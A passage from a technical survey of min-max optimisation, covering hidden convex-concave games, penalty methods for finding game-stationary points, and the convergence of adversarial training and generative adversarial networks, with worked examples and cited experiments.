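In return, the guarantee concerns the value function Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y). This matters when f is not concave in y, because a game-stationary point may then not solve the min-max problem. For example, let f(x, y) = xy − y³/3, with y between −2 and 2 and x unrestricted. The only game-stationary point is (0, 0), where f is 0, but the maximising player could get 8/3 there by choosing y = −2. The min-max solution is x = 1, where Φ is 2/3.

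### Convex–concave in the outputs but not in the weights

The preference games for language models were strongly convex–strongly concave in the players' probabilities, but not in the weights of the networks that compute them. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) studies such problems under the name of hidden convex–concave games. The players choose weights x and y, two networks turn these into outputs P(x) and Q(y), and the payoff is

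f(x, y) = h(P(x), Q(y)), with h convex in P and concave in Q.

Under mild assumptions, continuous gradient descent ascent on the weights brings the outputs to the saddle point of h or keeps them near it.

A rate requires more. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs P with respect to the weights x, and suppose that J stretches every direction in output space by at least σ, so that |Jᵀv| ≥ σ|v| for every v. If h is strongly convex in P with constant μ, then

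½|∂f/∂x|² = ½|Jᵀ∂h/∂P|² ≥ ½σ²|∂h/∂P|² ≥ μσ²(f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)).

This is the PŁ condition with constant μσ². The same argument for y gives the two-sided condition, and with it exponential convergence.

The bound is weak when σ is small. In the smallest preference game, a single weight w determines the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), whose derivative is p(1 − p). This derivative is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the PŁ constant, which scales with its square, is about 640 times smaller at the second point. In larger networks, J can lose rank, which makes σ zero, and then the bound gives no rate.

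Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, control σ by making the networks very wide. They consider two-layer networks with smooth units and random Gaussian starting weights. The payoff is a strongly convex function of the first network's outputs, minus a strongly convex function of the second's, plus a bilinear term that couples them. With high probability, σ is large enough at the start. The proof then bounds the length of the path of alternating gradient descent ascent, which shows that the weights stay close to their starting values and σ stays large. The method brings the duality gap below ε in a number of steps proportional to (L/μ)³ log(1/ε).

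Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the required width grows like n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 inputs, the hidden layer needs about a million units. With 50,000 examples and 3,000 inputs, it needs about 40 billion. Comparable results for ordinary training require a width that grows only like n. The theorem shows that hidden convexity can make games between networks tractable, but it does not cover networks of the size that people train.

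### Penalising the slope in y

Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, avoid any assumption that a stationary y is close to optimal. Their method, published in September 2026, looks only for a game-stationary point and turns the search into minimisation. For p > L, define

S(x, y) = max over v of [f(x, v) − (p/2)|v − y|²] − f(x, y).

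This is what the maximising player can gain by moving away from y when movement carries a penalty. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the slope of f in y is zero. The maximisation over v is strongly concave, so gradient ascent solves it quickly. The method then minimises

f(x, y) + M·S(x, y)

over x and y together, for a large fixed M. Gradient descent lowers this one function at every step, which supplies the measure of progress that minimax problems otherwise lack. The total is of order 1/ε² queries, up to a logarithm, as in plain nonconvex minimisation.

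A stationary point of the new function also has to be a stationary point of f, and this is where a condition comes in. Suppose that, for a given x, f behaves like −(h/2)y² near y = 0. Then S is h²y²/(2(p + h)), and the new function has its minimum in y at zero only if

M > 1 + p/h.

With p = 4, M must exceed 5 when h = 1 and 401 when h = 0.01. When h = 0, no finite M is enough. Dong and colleagues therefore exclude flat stationary points by requiring the matrix of second derivatives in y to be invertible at every stationary y in the relevant region. Its eigenvalues may be positive or negative, so f can have local minima and saddle points in y. Dong and colleagues also assume that the points where the new function is below a certain level lie in a compact set.

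Many functions meet the first requirement, because a flat stationary point occurs only where the slope and a curvature are both zero. As x varies, however, two stationary choices of y can merge, and the curvature is zero where they merge. This happens at the origin for the function xy − y³/3. Near-flat points are allowed but require a large M, and the constant in front of 1/ε² grows with M. The result is therefore compatible with the exponential lower bound for general smooth functions.

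Dong and colleagues tested the method on quadratic games with 3 and 30 variables, in which f curves upwards in half of the y-directions. The method reduced the gradient to a millionth in 14,586 gradient evaluations with 3 variables and 9,910 with 30. Gradient descent ascent diverged with all three pairs of step sizes they tried. In these games the maximising player can raise f without limit, so Φ is infinite everywhere and no min-max solution exists, but the method still reaches the stationary point.

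Their regression example shows how little such a point may reveal about the worst case. A model has one parameter x, an adversary picks the label u between −5 and 5, and the loss is

½(x − u)² + 10x² + 23(cos x − 1).

At x = 0 and u = 0, both slopes are zero and the loss is 0. This u is the adversary's worst choice, since u = 5 or u = −5 would raise the loss to 12.5. Any condition that makes stationary replies globally optimal therefore fails here. Dong and colleagues' condition holds after they smooth the constraint on u, and their method accepts the point as a solution.

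The method is guaranteed to return a pair at which neither player can gain to first order, which anyone can check by computing the two slopes. This guarantee does not bound the loss that a stronger adversary could cause, and the pair need not be a local minimax point. In this example, x = 0 minimises the worst-case loss, but the loss at the returned pair is 0, while the worst-case loss is 12.5.

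## Neural networks: adversarial training and generative adversarial networks

When both players' choices pass through a neural network, f is usually neither convex in x nor concave in y, and no general theorem guarantees that training finds a good solution. Training still often succeeds in practice. The main difficulty in adversarial training is that the attacker has many nearly equally good best responses, while in generative adversarial networks it is that the two networks' parameters cycle instead of converging.

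### An attacker with a hard limit

The usual form of adversarial training puts no price on the attacker's changes and only limits their size. For an image a and network weights x, the attacker chooses y to

maximise ℓ(x, a + y), with every entry of y between −r and r,

where r is so small that people hardly notice the change. The minimising player tries to lower the average of these maxima over the training images. Nothing makes the loss concave in y, so an attacker who climbs by small steps may stop at a poor local maximum.

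Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their attack shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the limits, and repeats until the loss levels off. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as random points within the limits, and the loss dipped between them.

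The landscape therefore seemed to have many peaks of nearly equal height. On 0.2xy − cos y, an attacker at the wrong peak can underestimate Φ by 0.63, but when the peaks are equally high, any of them gives the right value. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the attacker's problem was tractable and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their best networks correctly classified more than 89 per cent of MNIST images and 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under their strongest attacks.

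Random restarts reveal little about peaks that are hard to reach. If ascent finds a higher peak from only a fraction p of starting points, 100,000 random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000. That is about 0.005 per cent for p = 1/10,000 but 99 per cent for p = 1/10,000,000. Tiny fractions are normal in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a region half as wide as the box in every direction fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of it, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist, but reply that an attacker who relies on gradients would not find them either. This is a sensible standard for security against such attackers, but convergence theorems need Φ, the height of the highest peak.

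### When several inputs tie

Having many equal peaks creates a problem for the minimising player. Mądry and colleagues update the weights with the gradient of the loss at the worst input found. A corollary in their paper stated that a small step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss whenever the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture by one of them, gives a counterexample that also appeared in worst-group training:

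Φ(x) = max over |y| ≤ 1 of xy = |x|.

At x = 0 every y is a best response. If the attacker returns y = 1, the slope in x is 1, so the minimising player moves left, which raises Φ however small the step is.

No step could have lowered Φ at x = 0, which is its minimum. With two weights, the update can fail to lower Φ even where another direction would. Suppose two attacks produce the losses x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂, which tie at (0, 0). Their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient leads to (−0.1, −0.2), where the first loss is −0.5 but the second is 0.3, so the worst-case loss has risen from 0 to 0.3. A step of the same size against the average gradient, (1, 0), would have lowered both losses to −0.1.

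When several attacks tie for the highest loss, the general form of Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which Φ changes in a given direction as the largest of the rates for those attacks, so a useful direction must lower the loss for all of them. Latorre and colleagues therefore collect several attacks on each input and combine their gradients. They look for the weights on these gradients that give the steepest descent, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

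Exact ties are rare, because for a smooth loss Φ has a gradient at almost every x. Near ties can cause the same harm when steps are not tiny. In the example with two weights, only the first attack is worst at (0, 0.01). A step of 0.1 from there raises the worst-case loss from 0.02 to 0.28, and only steps shorter than about 0.013 lower it. Near ties also seem to be common. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of undated seminar slides by Cevher, shows attacks on the same image that end well apart but with similar losses. Equal peaks therefore make the minimising player's gradient unreliable, even though they make the attacker's value reliable.

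Experimental results are mixed. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, the combined gradient made training on CIFAR-10 more stable, and networks became robust faster in the early stages. Those networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals using statistics of the current batch of images. For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, training with a single attack still gave better results, which current theory cannot explain, according to the paper. According to Cevher's autumn 2023 lecture, the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

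The counterexample disproves the corollary, but adversarial training might still converge when the loss is smooth and the attacker gets close to the true maximum. A method can make progress over many steps even if some of them raise Φ. On |x|, for example, steps of a fixed size end up moving back and forth around the minimum, and shorter steps stay closer to it. Jin and colleagues' guarantee for gradient descent with an approximate maximiser also does not require a unique best response.

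An attacker who falls well short of the maximum is a greater danger. Let f(x, y) = xy², with x between 0 and 1 and y between −1 and 1. The value function is Φ(x) = x, so the minimising player should lower x. But if the attacker starts at y = 0, the slope in y is zero and the attacker stays there. The slope in x, which is y², is also zero, so x does not move either. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that descent can stall in this way. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) noted that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks, but reported that training with them gives good robustness in practice.

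### An attacker with the wrong objective

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute some of the shortcomings of adversarial training to the loss function. The goal is to misclassify few images, but the players usually compete over the cross-entropy, −log of the probability the network gives to the correct class.

In an example from Cevher's lecture, an attack on a picture of a dog makes the network assign probability 0.49 to dog, 0.51 to cat and 0 to two other classes. A second attack gives probabilities of 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the same classes. Only the first attack causes a misclassification, but its cross-entropy is 0.71 and that of the second is 1.35, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the second. Minimising cross-entropy limits the error because cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an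 upper bound on it, but an attack that raises this bound need not raise the error.

Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise a separate objective, the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct one, while the classifier still minimises cross-entropy. The players' objectives are no longer exactly opposed, so guarantees for minimax problems do not carry over directly.

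Cevher's lecture reports tests on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly under attack, at the best point of training and at the end.

| Attack used in training | Single-step attack, end | Ten-step attack, best | Ten-step attack, end | Margin attack, best | Margin attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 94.2 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 40.3 | 0.0 |
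| Ten steps | 47.4 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 43.6 | 40.2 |
| Margin, ten steps | 51.1 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.5 | 44.4 |

The network in the first row looks almost perfectly robust against the weak attack used to train it, but a ten-step attack defeats it nearly every time. The second row fits the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues reasonably well, because at the best point of training the margin attack lowers accuracy by only three points more than the ten-step attack does. That network then loses about seven points by the end of training, while the one trained on margins loses almost nothing. This decline, known as robust overfitting, is measured on new images, so it does not show that training failed to lower the worst-case loss on the training images.

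Training can also cycle if each player moves all the way to a best response. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can happen even when the classifier is linear and the game has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust.

For example, suppose a classifier uses a single feature that equals 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.2. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, so that positive values mean "cat", the attacker shifts the feature to −0.1 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. A classifier retrained on the shifted data reverses its weight. The attacker then shifts the feature to 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, and retraining makes the weight positive again. At the equilibrium, the weight is zero and the attacker makes the feature zero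 for both animals. Updating the weight in small steps avoids the large swings. If the loss is linear and x is the weight, the value function is 0.2|x| − 0.1x, and gradient descent on it stays close to zero.

### A generator with one parameter

In a generative adversarial network, x holds the weights of the generator and y those of the discriminator. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the game to one parameter each. Every real sample is the number 0, and the generator always produces the number x. The discriminator gives a sample a the score ya, where a high score marks it as fake. Apart from a constant, the payoff is

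f(x, y) = φ(xy), where φ(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

The generator minimises f, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Near this point, f is approximately ½xy plus a constant because φ has slope ½ at zero, so training circles the equilibrium as it does on xy. Training also circles further out, because the partial derivatives of f are those of xy multiplied by φ′(xy).

When x is positive, the discriminator raises y, which pushes x towards zero. When x reaches zero, y is at its largest, so x overshoots. At x = 0 the payoff does not depend on y, so nothing moves y back to zero.

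The gradient of the value function Φ does not help locate the solution, because Φ is flat except for a single drop at x = 0. For any other x, the discriminator can bring φ(xy) arbitrarily close to 0 by making y large with the right sign. At x = 0 the payoff is −log 2. Mescheder and colleagues found that using different step sizes for the two players did not help either.

The Wasserstein GAN variant replaces φ(t) with t and limits the discriminator's slope. With |y| ≤ 1, this is the game from the tie counterexample, so the best response jumps at x = 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with a fixed step size and a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step does not always converge.

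Like the single point 0 on the number line, real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can have steep slopes leading away from that part without changing its scores on real images, just as ya is 0 at a = 0 for every y. Nagarajan and Kolter proved local convergence in 2017 for data spread through the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues' example shows that local convergence can fail without this assumption.

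### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

The slope of the score ya is y, so a penalty on its square subtracts (γ/2)y² from the payoff. With the coupling set to 1 for simplicity, the game near the solution is

f(x, y) = xy − (γ/2)y²,

and in continuous time the players follow

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x − γy.

Half the squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate −γy². The penalty acts only on y, but the rotation keeps turning errors in x into errors in y, which the penalty reduces. Each full turn around the origin multiplies the distance by about 0.73 when γ = 0.1 and by about 0.20 when γ = 0.5.

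Convergence to the solution is fastest at γ = 2, where the rotation stops. Below that value, the distance to the solution decays at the rate γ/2. Above it, the slower of the two rates is γ/2 − √(γ²/4 − 1), which is only 0.10 at γ = 10. Convergence is slow at large γ because a heavy penalty flattens the game's value function, which is again x²/(2γ).

Convergence also depends on the step size. If γ < 2 and both updates use step size η, one step of gradient descent ascent multiplies areas by 1 − ηγ + η². The pair converges only if η < γ, so a weaker penalty γ requires smaller steps.

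In the original game with φ, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the real and generated samples has the same effect near the solution as the penalty with γ = σ²/2.

For networks, the penalty is γ/2 times the average squared length of the score's gradient with respect to the image, taken over either real or generated images. Mescheder and colleagues proved that gradient descent ascent with this penalty and small enough steps converges at an exponential rate, provided it starts near a solution. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. Another popular penalty, used in WGAN-GP, pushes the gradient's length towards 1 instead of 0. Training with this penalty fails to converge on the one-parameter model. Engineers had already used it successfully on images, and Mescheder and colleagues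 did not explain that success.

They also compared five training methods on four two-dimensional datasets with six network designs, running each for 50,000 iterations and choosing the best settings for each method. The penalties centred on zero did slightly better than no penalty and than WGAN-GP. The difference was larger on images. Without a penalty, training soon collapsed to a narrow range of outputs, while the penalty on real images gave stable training for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels. These image results show that the penalty is useful, but they do not establish that training converged. As the paper notes, no measure reliably detects non-convergence in so many dimensions.

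### Where trained networks end up

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for circling in real networks and asked whether training ends at a local saddle point. They trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 10,000 samples from a mixture of two Gaussians. They used two losses, WGAN-GP and the "non-saturating" loss, in which the generator's aim is not exactly the opposite of the discriminator's. They used extragradient for the mixture and, in the results they report for images, a version of extragradient combined with Adam, an adaptive method.

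At the end of training they computed three things:

- the length of the players' combined gradient, to check that the pair was nearly stationary;
- the largest eigenvalues of the matrix that describes both players' motion nearby, where imaginary parts indicate rotation and real parts indicate attraction or repulsion;
- the largest eigenvalues, by absolute value, of each player's own matrix of second derivatives.

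The gradients were small and most of the end points were attracting. Every combination of loss and dataset showed rotation. With the non-saturating loss, the eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, as in the one-parameter model without a penalty. With WGAN-GP, they were shifted towards attraction, as happens in the model when the term −(γ/2)y² is added.

The generator never ended at a local minimum of its own loss. The loss always curved downwards in some direction, and one clearly negative eigenvalue is enough to rule out a local saddle point. The generator still produced good samples. This is the situation at the origin of −x² + 5xy − y², where the minimising player could gain if the other player stood still, but the other player reacts. Berard and colleagues compare it to a ball that stays in place on a saddle-shaped surface because the surface spins quickly enough.

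That comparison suggests describing the end points of training as local minimax points, but the measurements only partly support this. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was not at a local optimum either, which rules out even the counterpart of a local minimax point. Some end points were not attracting but gave samples about as good as the others, so good samples appear to be weak evidence that training has reached any particular kind of solution.

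There may be no saddle point to find. Li, Farnia and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Farnia and Ozdaglar, along with the work of Jin and colleagues, for the fact that nonconvex–nonconcave games can lack one. A small generative example shows how this happens. Let half the real samples be −1 and half 1, and let the generator produce a single number x. The discriminator chooses any score function D whose slope is at most 1, and the payoff is

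D(x) − ½D(−1) − ½D(1).

If the generator moves first, it does best by choosing some x between −1 and 1, and the discriminator then gets 1 with D(a) = −|a − x|. If the discriminator moves first, the generator picks whichever of −1 and 1 has the lower score, so the payoff is at most 0. The min-max is 1 and the max-min is 0, so no saddle point exists. If the generator can instead produce −1 and 1 equally often, a saddle point exists, with payoff 0. The existence of a saddle point can therefore depend on what the generator can produce, and Mescheder and colleagues' theorem assumes a generator that matches the data perfectly.

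### Step sizes in proofs and in practice

For nonconvex–strongly concave problems, the general proof for gradient descent ascent uses a discriminator step larger than the generator's by a factor of order κ², and a factor of order κ is necessary for the class. Yet in 2022 Li, Farnia and colleagues found that a step size of 0.001 for both players was enough to train WGAN-GP. They also cite evidence from a 2021 paper by Farnia and Ozdaglar that a smaller ratio between the two steps can help a trained model generalise to new data. Berard and colleagues used different learning rates for the two players.

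A small change to the one-parameter model shows why equal steps can be enough. Let

f(x, y) = −(c/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y², with cγ < 1,

and let y move s times as fast as x. For small steps, the pair converges if s > c/γ. The earlier example that needs a ratio above κ is, up to scale, the case c = 1 and γ = 1/κ. In the original model c is zero, so any positive ratio works. Berard and colleagues found that the generator's loss does curve downwards in some directions, so c is positive for real networks. Equal steps then suffice if the discriminator's curvature is stronger in the directions that respond to the generator. Measuring each player's curvature separately, as they did, does not settle whether it is.

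Equal step sizes can converge slowly. When c = 0 and γ = 0.1, κ is about 10.5, and the best equal step size, 0.05, takes about 5,500 steps to reduce the distance a thousandfold. A step size of 0.9 for y and 0.9/400 for x takes about 270. The ratio of 400 is of order κ², so in this example the large ratios in the proofs are close to what works best.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues extended their analysis of gradient descent ascent with two step sizes to functions with kinks, such as those that ReLU units produce. When f is strongly concave in y, the method needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁶ queries, up to logarithms, compared with 1/ε² for smooth functions. The bound rises to order 1/ε⁸ when f is merely concave in y. Both bounds require concavity in y, which a discriminator network does not generally provide.

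The negative step sizes of Shugart and Altschuler approximate consensus optimisation, a method that engineers had already used for generative adversarial networks. Consensus optimisation adds a term to each player's step that pushes towards smaller gradients for both players. Mescheder and colleagues showed in 2018 that it converges when applied to the one-parameter model. The convergence proofs for negative steps cover convex–concave functions. Outside that class, making the gradients small can lead to any stationary pair, including one where the discriminator's reply is the worst available.
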